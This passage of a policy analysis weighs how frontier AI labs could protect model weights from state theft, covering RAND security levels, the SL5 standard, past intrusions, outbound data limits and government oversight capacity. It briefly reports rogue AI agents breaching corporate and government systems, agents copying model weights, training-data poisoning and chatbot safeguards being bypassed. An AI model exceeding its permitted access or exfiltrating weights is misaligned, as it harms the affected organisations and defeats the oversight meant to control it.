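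| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services, which can run over 100 a year | Isolate the weights, limit in hardware how fast data can leave, vet investors, build four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Keep weights on a completely isolated network except for production use, supervise everyone who enters, match the protection of top-secret intelligence, build eight independent layers |

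RAND concluded that SL5 was not possible in 2024, and that a lab would probably need help from the national security community to implement all of SL5's measures. It attached no such condition to SL4. If RAND is right, a private company could stop most of a foreign intelligence service's ordinary operations, but not its best effort.

That conclusion is a summary of expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the first group is right, a rich company can protect itself and the case for laissez-faire is strong. If the second group is right, no approach would keep the state out, including a mandate. Mandate and partnership both make sense only if SL3 is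 not enough but stronger measures could seriously hinder such an operation.

The answer also depends on how much the model matters. A state has no reason to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal a model it could match within weeks, so a lab with such a model may need only SL3 or SL4. But if a model could decide which state leads, the lab should expect the strongest attack a rival can mount. People who expect models that important soon therefore can't assume a lab is secure because it has stopped routine espionage.

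### A standard for the hardest case

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, is trying to turn the highest security level into something a lab could build. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything publicly known, who spend years on the operation and have up to $1 billion. The attacker can also use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

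This last advantage matters as much as the money. RAND notes that people often judge a system's security by what it would cost to break in, but that a state has usually paid most of that cost already, because it develops a tool once and uses it against many targets. A lab that matched the attacker's $1 billion would still lack the state's earlier investment.

The standard's web edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), contains 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, physical protection, personnel and supply chain. The families come from a general catalogue of controls that the US government uses. The main idea is to put the weights in "weight enclaves", small, isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only code that the lab has tested and signed. Staff work in shielded rooms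 without wireless devices, and nobody may be there alone.

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, including buildings, chips and staff. Its goal is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. No lab would have to use this option. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, with a note that taking part does not imply endorsement.

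SL5 would also prevent researchers from writing and running code interactively inside an enclave. It might make training one model across several sites impossible, because labs would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media. People who fear that security will slow American labs down can cite the standard itself.

### Where the labs are now

In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought the most advanced labs might have begun some SL4 work and that some others were much further behind. If she was right, the typical lab was not yet ready to stop a disloyal employee or a major criminal group, let alone a state.

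She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no lab states its level publicly. The estimate is also more than a year old. The Institute for Security and Technology agrees on its project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that current best practice does not reach SL5. It expects that, without a change of course, labs will automate AI research before they can protect it at that level. Both estimates come from people who campaign for stronger security but also have unusual access to the labs' security staff.

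The labs' statements are hard to compare with these estimates. When former employees criticised OpenAI's security in the autumn of 2026, a spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. She didn't say which security level the company had reached or name any test it had passed. A lab can spend heavily and still be at SL3, so her statement is compatible with Thiergart's estimate.

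Anthropic has been unusually clear in admitting the limits of its defences. The policy under which it raised its security in May 2025 aimed to protect against criminal groups and corporate spies, but not against state programmes that target the company specifically. That was the company's aim in 2025, and it is little evidence of what its defences could do by the end of 2026.

The Indian Express also reported, citing five people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI employees had been raising concerns about security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Anyone who could access the company's code could see the technical details behind many of its projects. One of the five said that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure in August 2026. The sources are anonymous and some of the complaints are years old, so the account is weaker evidence about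 OpenAI's current security than about its past security.

Labs have a good reason not to describe their defences in detail, since doing so would help an attacker. But without those details, a legislator deciding between a mandate and laissez-faire has to rely on one expert's estimate, a spokesperson's assurance and a few leaks.

### The record of thefts and intrusions

The public cases that people often group together as "theft of AI" fall into four kinds, which provide quite different evidence about whether a company can keep a state out.

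The clearest case of insider theft is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Over about a year from May 2022, he copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while building ties with two Chinese companies. The files did not include model weights. Google discovered the copying only months after he had finished. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government sent him.

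In a more recent case, which has not reached a verdict, the Justice Department said on 13 October 2026 that federal agents had arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing reported by The Indian Express, he also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. The recruitment attempt does not prove that an intelligence service was directing the engineer.

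If the charge is true, the recorder was much better suited to stealing ideas than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a lab can lock weights in one place, but methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND found 44 ways of stealing them. OpenAI found the recorder, and its spokesperson cites this as a sign that the security programme works. Critics can reply that an employee still got it into the room.

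Disputes between companies belong in this group too. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for OpenAI. The case involves no foreign state, but a state could recruit an employee with the same access.

The best-known network intrusion took place at OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had stolen details from an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Outsiders cannot check this, but if the executives were right, someone with far fewer resources than a state read a leading lab's internal discussions.

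Distillation is the third kind, and has the strongest official evidence of Chinese involvement. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six China-based companies of large-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The campaigns show how much Chinese companies want American capabilities, but they aren't evidence of how well the labs protect their weights, because distillation needs only a model's ordinary answers.

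Finally, some models have leaked without the help of a spy, after their developers shared them with outsiders. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone soon posted the weights online. A model from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024 after the company shared it with customers. A lab can prevent such leaks by giving the weights to fewer people.

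Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He may well be right, given how many people the labs have hired and how little vetting he describes. But there is no public case behind his claim, the article gives no evidence for his figure, and a competent spy would avoid being noticed by colleagues. His complaint about vetting is more useful than his number because he saw the hiring process himself.

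None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a state. That is only slightly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *AI Security Priorities* that disclosed attacks are only a fraction of the total, especially against targets as valuable as frontier AI.

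Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, and a 20% chance that the public would have learned of such a theft. After hearing of no theft, that person should lower the first estimate only to about 44%. Both figures are invented, but the change will be small whenever most thefts stay secret. The lack of news also does not support people who are sure that such thefts have happened.

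### What the Microsoft and telecoms breaches can show

With so little evidence about AI labs, people look at what states have done to other large companies. In 2023 Chinese hackers got into Microsoft's cloud email service and read the messages of senior American officials. Later that year, Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the mailboxes of Microsoft's own executives. By the end of 2024, the White House had counted at least nine American telecoms companies breached by the Chinese group Salt Typhoon.

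These cases show that money and experience are not enough to keep out a state intelligence service. Microsoft was breached even though it sells security products to much of the world and has been fighting state hackers for far longer than any AI lab has existed. Supporters of laissez-faire who think labs will be safe because they are rich and employ clever people have to explain why the same advantages did not protect Microsoft.

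We cannot tell from these cases how likely a state is to succeed against a lab, because we hear about successful attacks that someone later discovered and hardly ever about failed attempts. Labs also differ from these targets. A telephone company has old equipment in thousands of places and must stay connected to everyone, while a lab can keep its most valuable files in a few buildings. The hackers who broke into Microsoft were after email, which is small and which thousands of people need to open every day. Weights are much larger, and very few people need to copy them. But a lab's staff share its methods in the same kind of messages that the hackers took from Microsoft.

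The breaches also don't prove that a private company cannot keep a state out. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated the 2023 email breach and concluded that it was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. That suggests Microsoft neglected security, though people often cite the breach as evidence that companies are helpless against states.

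RAND infers that the requirements and resources the government already provides for critical infrastructure do not reliably keep foreign states out. It cites an American intelligence assessment that several foreign services can penetrate and disrupt that infrastructure. Government agencies have also suffered serious breaches themselves, which bears on whether they could do better at securing labs.

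### A limit on how fast data can leave

A lab can set up some strong protections without a government's help. For example, it can install hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. Even an intruder who took over every computer inside couldn't exceed that limit, and the weights are so large that sending them out would take a long time.

Take a model whose weights fill 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes. At 1 megabyte per second, they need 2 million seconds to leave.

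| Outbound limit | Time for 2 terabytes to leave |
|---|---|
| 100 megabytes per second | About 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | About 23 days |
| 0.2 megabytes per second | About 116 days |

At the highest limit, a thief could start after the staff went home and finish before they came back. At 1 megabyte per second, the security team would have three weeks to notice a steady, unauthorized flow of data. At the lowest limit, the theft would take almost as long as the four months that the state in the earlier worked example would have needed to build its own equivalent, so it would save the state almost no time even if nobody ever noticed.

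Thiergart and colleagues make such a limit central to their standard because it still works when the lab's other defences have failed and its staff have detected nothing. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary controls of this kind, so a company can put the idea into practice.

A limit on outbound data also limits the answers a lab can send to users. A word of English takes about six bytes, so 1 megabyte per second carries roughly 170,000 words each second, which is plenty for a research department. But a public service that answered a million people at once, at 20 words a second each, would need about 120 megabytes per second, and at that rate an attacker could copy out the weights in under five hours. If a lab spreads the service over many sites that each hold a copy of the weights, it has to count the outbound data from all of them together.

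This may explain why the experts RAND consulted disagreed about output limits. Some said the limits were extremely useful and would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would do that work great harm. The first view fits an unreleased model that only a lab's own researchers use, and the second fits a popular product. Output limits therefore work best on unreleased models, which are also the ones a rival state would most like to have.

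The limit does not protect small secrets. A ten-kilobyte description of a new training method passes through the slowest limit in the table in a twentieth of a second, and a person can memorize it and walk out. Distillation also gets past the limit, because it uses answers that the lab means to send. The limit can't stop people from carrying the weights out on a disk, so the same standard requires guarded rooms and two-person rules.

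### What only a state can supply

Between January and March 2025, Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They asked which protections labs found hardest to put in place and where the government could offer something nobody else could. The opportunities they identified, such as intelligence and staff vetting, largely match the help NSPM-11 later offered. Interviews about where government could help were unlikely to show that labs could manage without it. Still, a company cannot buy some of the help they identified.

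The first is classified intelligence. A lab sees what happens on its own network, while the NSA may learn what a foreign service is planning before the attack starts, or recognise a method it has seen used against someone else. With a warning, a security team could know which supplier to stop trusting or which flaw to fix that night. The September warning about distillation is a small example. It covered campaigns against the models of several competing companies, each of which would normally see only the traffic to its own models.

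Government vetting is hard for a company to replicate. An employer can check references and criminal records, but it cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's foreign contacts. The SL5 standard has five levels of private vetting. Thiergart and colleagues call this the best approximation of government clearances that the private sector can manage, but leave open whether it is good enough. Extending the government's system to the labs would not work either, according to Thiergart, because clearances take too long and many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens. A partnership would therefore have to design a new vetting system.

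Counter-intelligence means finding foreign spies and disrupting their work. A company can monitor its staff and search its conference rooms, but it cannot follow a suspected handler around a city, run agents inside a foreign service or arrest anybody. OpenAI found the hidden recorder, but federal agents made the arrest. A company also can't threaten the state behind an operation. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the top priority in AI security, and only a government can carry one out. Several of these researchers work for Irregular, which sells security services to labs and would profit from some of their other recommendations, though probably not much from that one.

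Labs also have limited influence over the companies that make their hardware. At SL5, the chips have to protect the weights even from someone who controls the host computer or can physically open it. Thiergart and colleagues found that current commercial chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on the host computer's processor for protection, and commercial chips are not designed with physical attacks in mind. New security features take years to develop, and a lab has to ask for them while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. The largest labs may have enough buying power to get the features they ask for. The government has more ways to influence suppliers and can offer things that ordinary customers cannot get, including its Trusted Foundry programme for secure chip manufacturing and encryption devices certified by the NSA for classified networks.

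One weakness would remain whether a lab or a government ran security. Labs train their models on huge amounts of outside data, and an attacker can hide material in it that later makes a model misbehave. According to the standard, nobody yet has a reliable way to detect this when the attacker is skilled. A government could pay for research, but it has no solution to give the labs.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

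Supporters of a mandate and supporters of partnership both say that labs should not be left to defend themselves against states, but often for different reasons. One is that labs lack something the government has, so the remedy is for the government to provide it. The other is that labs could protect themselves better but choose not to, perhaps because they fear losing ground to competitors, so the remedy is to require them to do it.

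Neither a legal mandate nor government help solves the problem that the other is meant to solve. A law that requires labs to vet their staff as thoroughly as the CIA does will not give them the CIA's files. If a lab lets too many employees see its secrets, an offer of help from the NSA makes no difference, because the lab could already have restricted access by itself.

The evidence that a private company cannot keep out a state intelligence service is strongest at SL5, the highest security level. RAND says SL5 probably requires government help, and Thiergart says it requires industry and government to work together, unlike SL4 and below. Nevo, who led the RAND study, built his proposal for a national sprint around the same gap. Much of this evidence comes from an overlapping group of people, so it is less independent than the number of publications suggests. But readers can check the list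 of things that only a state can supply, such as the power of arrest, without having to trust that group.

The evidence that labs "will not" secure themselves is about lower security levels. If Thiergart's estimate was right, labs in 2025 had not finished work that RAND thought a company could do without help. The Indian Express reported that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. OpenAI's decision to move a quarter of its production engineers suggests that a lab will act under enough pressure, and that the company could have done so earlier.

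A sensible mandate would therefore set different requirements for different security levels. Congress could require SL3 now and SL4 after a period of preparation, because companies can plausibly reach both. If it required SL5 today, labs would have to stop work or pretend to comply, so the law could only require them to prepare for SL5 while the government supplied its share.

This division is less clear in practice, because labs will be unable to do some things later if they are unwilling to prepare for them now. A lab that doesn't talk to chip designers in 2026 may truthfully say in 2029 that no suitable chip exists. Partnership has the same weakness if labs can put off accepting help indefinitely. To address this without compulsion, Thiergart suggested offering labs cheaper power or exemptions from building rules once they reach a certain security level.

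NSPM-11 offers government help to "willing" companies, and the labs' response could show which claim is closer to the truth. If labs accept vetting and testing and then reach SL4, it will be hard to argue that only a law could have made them do it. If the help is good and they turn it down, the case for a mandate becomes much stronger. But someone outside the labs would have to check which level they had reached, and a purely voluntary partnership gives nobody the right to do that.

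## Whether the government is competent to set and enforce security

People who distrust the government with lab security often confuse the worry that officials might do the job badly with the worry that they might use their new power for something else. A government can have either problem without the other, so evidence of incompetence is little help in judging the risk of abuse.

Incompetence does more damage under a mandate than under a partnership, because a lab can ignore bad advice from the NSA but has to obey a bad rule, even if that takes its security staff away from a more serious weakness. Officials also need more expertise to run a mandate. In a partnership they only need to know something useful, such as which supplier a foreign intelligence service has compromised, but to enforce a mandate they have to judge whether a lab's defences are good enough, which is a different skill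 from keeping their own secrets.

### What RAND learned from other industries

Mitch and colleagues write that they studied seven American compliance regimes, but their overview lists eight: chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, contractors with classified information, contractors with other sensitive defence information, cloud services for federal agencies, health records and payment cards. They leave the cloud programme, FedRAMP, out of a later comparison but draw lessons from it throughout. The government runs six of the eight. The payment card industry runs its own, and the electricity industry shares control with the government.

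They concluded that a regime needs four elements: leadership with enough capacity, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. When any of these is weak, fewer firms comply and security has more gaps.

To enforce security, a government needs legal authority, expertise and staff. The Department of Health and Human Services enforces HIPAA, the law that protects patients' records, across more than a million organisations. At one point it had only 60 investigators, or one for roughly every 17,000 organisations. Sixty would be plenty for frontier AI, since each of the five leading labs could have twelve. It would be harder to find sixty people with the expertise to inspect the labs.

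Security requirements can be precise or flexible. A precise rule, such as one specifying which lock to fit, is easy for an inspector to check, but firms may comply without thinking about whether they are secure. A flexible rule requires firms to keep outsiders out and lets them choose how. This suits a varied industry, but the inspector then has to judge whether each firm's method is good enough. Nobody has yet built an SL5 facility, so early rules for that level would probably have to be flexible, and flexible rules take more skill to enforce.

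The evidence on verification is clearer. The Pentagon used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors checked a sample and found contractors without multifactor login and with poor protection for sensitive files. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment. Health regulators found similar problems once they began auditing companies instead of trusting self-assessments. These findings count against laissez-faire, because companies that had promised to meet a standard often had not met it. But private checks can fail too. In the payment card regime, some commercial scanning tools missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

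Enforcement includes fines, loss of a licence or contract, and bad publicity. Regulators use these sparingly and usually give a company time to fix the problem first.

Mitch and colleagues could not say which approach protects best because there was too little public data on the security of regulated firms. Their study is therefore good evidence about what makes firms comply, but much weaker evidence about whether compliance keeps spies out.

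### Chemical plants, the power grid and classified contractors

Three of the eight regimes show how differently the elements can fit together.

| Element | Chemical plants (CFATS) | Electricity grid (NERC CIP) | Contractors with classified information (NISP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | CISA | An industry body, with a federal regulator above it | The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
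| Requirements | 18 goals; each plant chooses its methods | Ten mandatory standards | Detailed rules that vary with the level of classification |
| Verification | Officials review each plant's security plan and inspect the site | Audits | Contractors report on their security procedures, and officials review them |
| Enforcement | Plans to fix gaps, then fines; none since 2023 | Fines, since Congress authorised them in 2005 | Loss of clearance; criminal charges for individuals |

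The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) applied only to plants that held large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Officials worked with each plant on a plan that suited its site, which is roughly how a regulator might treat a handful of very different labs. The programme's weakness was that it fell out of date. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that officials had not revised their cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, which is longer than GPT models have existed. Some plants said the standards no longer applied to them.

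The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted overwhelmingly to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Mitch and colleagues note that CISA can no longer enforce the rules. The lapse shows that Congress can end a programme by doing nothing, even though more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. It is not evidence that the programme's inspectors were incompetent. A lab that expected an AI law to lapse too would have reason to put off expensive work. This is a reason to end a mandate when open models catch up rather than on a fixed date.

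The power grid's rules were voluntary at first. In 1965 a blackout cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, and the industry formed what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Some power companies did not fully follow its standards, so NERC itself asked for legal authority. Congress granted it in 2005, two years after a larger blackout. The industry still drafts the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves and enforces them.

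This precedent is useful to somebody who doubts that officials understand AI, because engineers write the rules and the government makes them mandatory. But the rules may be weaker as a result. The GAO found in 2019 that the grid's standards did not fully cover the cybersecurity practices that a leading standards body recommended. Moving from voluntary standards to enforceable ones also took forty years and several blackouts. AI might never face the same pressure, because a lab may never notice that someone has copied its weights.

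The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) is the existing programme most like a lab mandate because it requires private companies to protect secrets from foreign spies. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that its precise rules were easy to follow, while other interviewees thought rules of this kind were too rigid for real workplaces. It is hard to know how well the programme works because the government usually keeps thefts of classified information secret. Some of the publicly known failures are serious. Edward Snowden and Harold Martin, who each took enormous amounts of NSA material, both worked for the cleared contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. They took much of it from the government's own systems, so the cases are better evidence about vetting than about how companies guard their premises.

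NISP also has the advantage that companies join because they want classified work, and can give up that work if they find the rules too strict. Under a mandate, the secrets would belong to the lab, which could escape the rules only if it stopped building frontier models.

### How well the government guards its own secrets

The best-known evidence against the government comes from places where it was protecting itself.

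In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then handled background checks for most federal staff, disclosed that hackers had stolen records on about 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China. The files included forms on which people applying for clearances had listed their relatives, foreign contacts and debts. The breach gives lab employees a reason to be wary of proposals that the government vet them. The office's inspector general had warned about its security for years, and in 2014 recommended that it consider shutting down systems without a valid security authorisation, but the office kept them running. The government had security requirements and an inspector competent to check them, but the inspector could not make the office act.

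A year later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. In 2017, North Korean hackers used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted hospitals across England. The case resembles the theft of model weights more closely than most, because the tools were digital files that anyone with a copy could use. Many proposals would put the NSA, which lost these tools, in charge of helping the labs.

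The Manhattan Project had fences, armed guards, mail censorship and strict limits on what each worker knew. Soviet intelligence still had sources at Los Alamos, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design, and historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Fuchs came with a British team, and the Americans relied on Britain to vet him. Much of what the spies passed on was knowledge in people's heads, and an AI lab could lose its training methods the same way.

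The problem persists. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), rogue AI agents from four American developers breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia this year. The breaches reflect about as badly on the developers as on the government.

These cases weaken the claim that weights would be safe if the government held them, which counts against Nevo's proposal for government-owned data centres. They count less against a mandate, because a regulator does not need to hold the weights. But it would hold security plans and inspection reports that describe each lab's vulnerabilities. In January 2024 hackers broke into the CISA system that stored this kind of information about chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had taken anything, but warned that they might have had access to the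 plants' security plans. A lab mandate should therefore limit how much the regulator collects, and inspectors could read the most sensitive documents at the lab without taking copies.

The government's successes in guarding secrets are harder to see than its failures, because failed attempts to break into classified networks usually go unreported. But officials have run isolated networks, secure rooms and clearance systems for decades, and few companies have comparable experience. Mitch and colleagues cite a comparison of security policies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which found that the labs had drawn on federal standards and NSA guidance, among other sources. This is evidence that the government can write useful requirements, but not that it can tell whether a lab has met them.

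### Supervising and testing private companies

Nuclear power offers better evidence on supervision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes operators report security events, sends more inspectors to plants with repeated or serious problems, and can revoke a licence. It also stages mock attacks on every plant, normally every three years. The companies own the plants and employ the guards, so officials are testing how well someone else's defences work, as they would need to do under a lab mandate.

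Supporters of the comparison rarely mention that the commission's rules do not require operators to protect against attack by a foreign government, since that is the armed forces' job. Even the strictest well-known regime for private companies therefore does not cover the attacker that matters at SL4 and SL5. Nuclear sites are also easier to protect, partly because a thief has to carry uranium out of the building but can copy model weights over a network. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) observes that nuclear sites also have physical barriers and mature security frameworks that cybersecurity lacks.

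Regulators can also lose competence. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, argue that the push for AI is undermining nuclear regulation. If they are right, the nuclear regulator is currently an awkward model for regulating AI.

The government could instead start by collecting incident reports, which requires less expertise from the regulator at first. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes this, drawing on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dual-use biology. A regulator could learn a lot from reports of failed intrusions and near misses. Reporting helps least with successful espionage, because a lab cannot report a theft it has not discovered.

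Federal agencies have some experience working with AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that by August 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, had worked with Anthropic for over a year on using Claude safely in top-secret settings. The two then built a filter that spotted harmful nuclear conversations with 96% accuracy in tests, which is the kind of help a partnership offers. In 2026 the GAO covertly tested four commercial chatbots and got past the safeguards of all four, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). Federal staff can evidently find faults in private AI products, but a team that can test a chatbot may not know how to get past a data centre's guards.

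### Staff, money and clearances in 2026

Three agencies would probably share the work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has an AI centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The NSA has a Super Intelligence Security Center, and CISA helps defend civilian networks. On 16 October 2026 the three agencies jointly published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act without instructions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the advice includes limiting agents' access, watching for agents that copy model weights, and using outside auditors.

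The practices are voluntary and are not about theft by a state. If a foreign spy tricked a lab's agent into copying the weights, the agencies would treat the agent as following instructions, so the theft would fall outside their definition of a control incident. Still, the three agencies agreed on detailed technical guidance for a new problem, which is part of setting a standard.

It is harder to judge whether the government has enough money and staff. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA for fiscal year 2027, along with protections for its staffing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. CISA had lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025. Its budget also has to cover federal networks and help for hospitals, water systems and local governments, which may leave little for AI labs. The NSA's budget and staff numbers are classified,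 so the public cannot tell whether the agency with the most relevant skills has staff to spare.

Hiring may be a tighter limit than money. The general federal pay scale has a maximum a little below $200,000 a year, far less than a frontier lab pays an experienced researcher. The NIST centre also has to replace people who leave. Paul Christiano, an inventor of a training technique that made ChatGPT possible, was its head of safety from 2024 to 2026 and is now only an adviser, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). One departure doesn't establish a trend, but losing someone like him affects a small centre more than it would a large lab.

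New inspectors would also need clearances to use classified intelligence about foreign spies. In late 2024, a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average. The wait may be shorter now, but an inspector who applied in July 2026 could easily still have been waiting in October, by which time Anthropic had finished three more models.

The NSA's director decides which models Trump's June order covers and also sets the classified threshold for that decision, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Officials would still make the final decision, as they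 do in FedRAMP. The proposal could face similar delays to FedRAMP, which has struggled to process applications fast enough, and some agencies have used uncertified cloud services while they waited.

Members of Congress seem to expect delays. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, says that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. Yet the bill he introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November would let a developer release a model if the NSA did not finish its review within 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. The deadline would protect developers from a slow agency, but an understaffed NSA would let models through unexamined. A similar deadline would work badly for lab security, because a lab could still be insecure if its inspection was late.

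It is also unsettled who would lead. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles in October that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority. If several committees each give a different agency part of the job, labs could face several sets of inspectors with no agency in charge.

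### Nuclear-style rules and the industry's doubts

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) makes the most confident recent case that the federal government is competent to set and enforce security. It names no author, so its appeal to "decades of national security expertise" is hard to assess. Unlike most bills in Congress, it covers lab security directly.

Under the proposal, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to define and publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, to check that safeguards matched the risk and protected the models from theft. Companies that supplied AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to disclose known risks, and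 could face penalties for concealing serious ones.

The hazard levels draw on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities, and this is where the comparison is weakest. The danger from a nuclear facility depends largely on the amount and type of radioactive material it holds, which engineers can measure. Nobody can measure a model's danger in the same way, and AISI's failed prediction about its hardest cyber range shows how far experts can misjudge it. But the framework also cites biosafety levels, which depend more on expert judgement about how easily a microbe spreads and how badly it harms people. Laboratories have used those levels for decades, so a scale can be useful without being exact, provided officials revise it more often than they revised the guidance for chemical plants.

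Embedded examiners have a mixed record too. The framework cites the supervision of large financial institutions as a model. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. An examiner inside a lab would need the authority to insist on repairs, and superiors willing to support that demand when the lab said it would delay its next model.

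The framework attributes doubts about the government's ability to set and enforce security to lost faith that the country can do hard things. That does little to answer Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of the cyber insurance company Cowbell, who said after Trump's June order that the government "simply isn't equipped to meaningfully oversee frontier AI models on its own" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*). Restoring that faith would not supply examiners who understand the models, and the framework does not specify how many it would need or where they would come from.

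Gupta's alternative is a public-private body funded by the labs and backed by regulatory authority. The electricity industry already has something close to this, so his objection is compatible with a mandate. But such a body might not be independent of the labs. METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A panel that advised Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that California license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that a lab could not choose its own. The state would then need to know enough to tell a good auditor from a bad one, but it would not have to do every audit itself.

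Gupta was talking about overseeing models, which is harder than inspecting the places that hold them. An examiner judging whether a model might deceive its users has to understand a technology that its own developers only partly understand. Checking whether too many people can read the weights, or whether visitors can reach the servers unescorted, takes skills that federal security officers and private auditors already have. Doubts about federal expertise are therefore a weak reason to oppose an SL3 requirement, but a much better reason to be wary of an SL5 requirement, because officials would have to judge defences that neither they nor the labs have ever built.

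## Whether the government would keep to security once it had the power

If Congress gave officials powers to prevent the theft of AI models, they could use those powers to decide who may use a model, or to punish a company that had annoyed them. Officials who controlled where labs keep their models and who may go near them could also concentrate control of AI in the executive branch.

The strictest of the designs by Mitch and colleagues would let a regulator suspend a lab's operations over poor security. Every lab has some weakness, so an official who wanted a lab to drop a customer, or to change its model's answers about the president, could threaten to act on a flaw that he had ignored at other labs.

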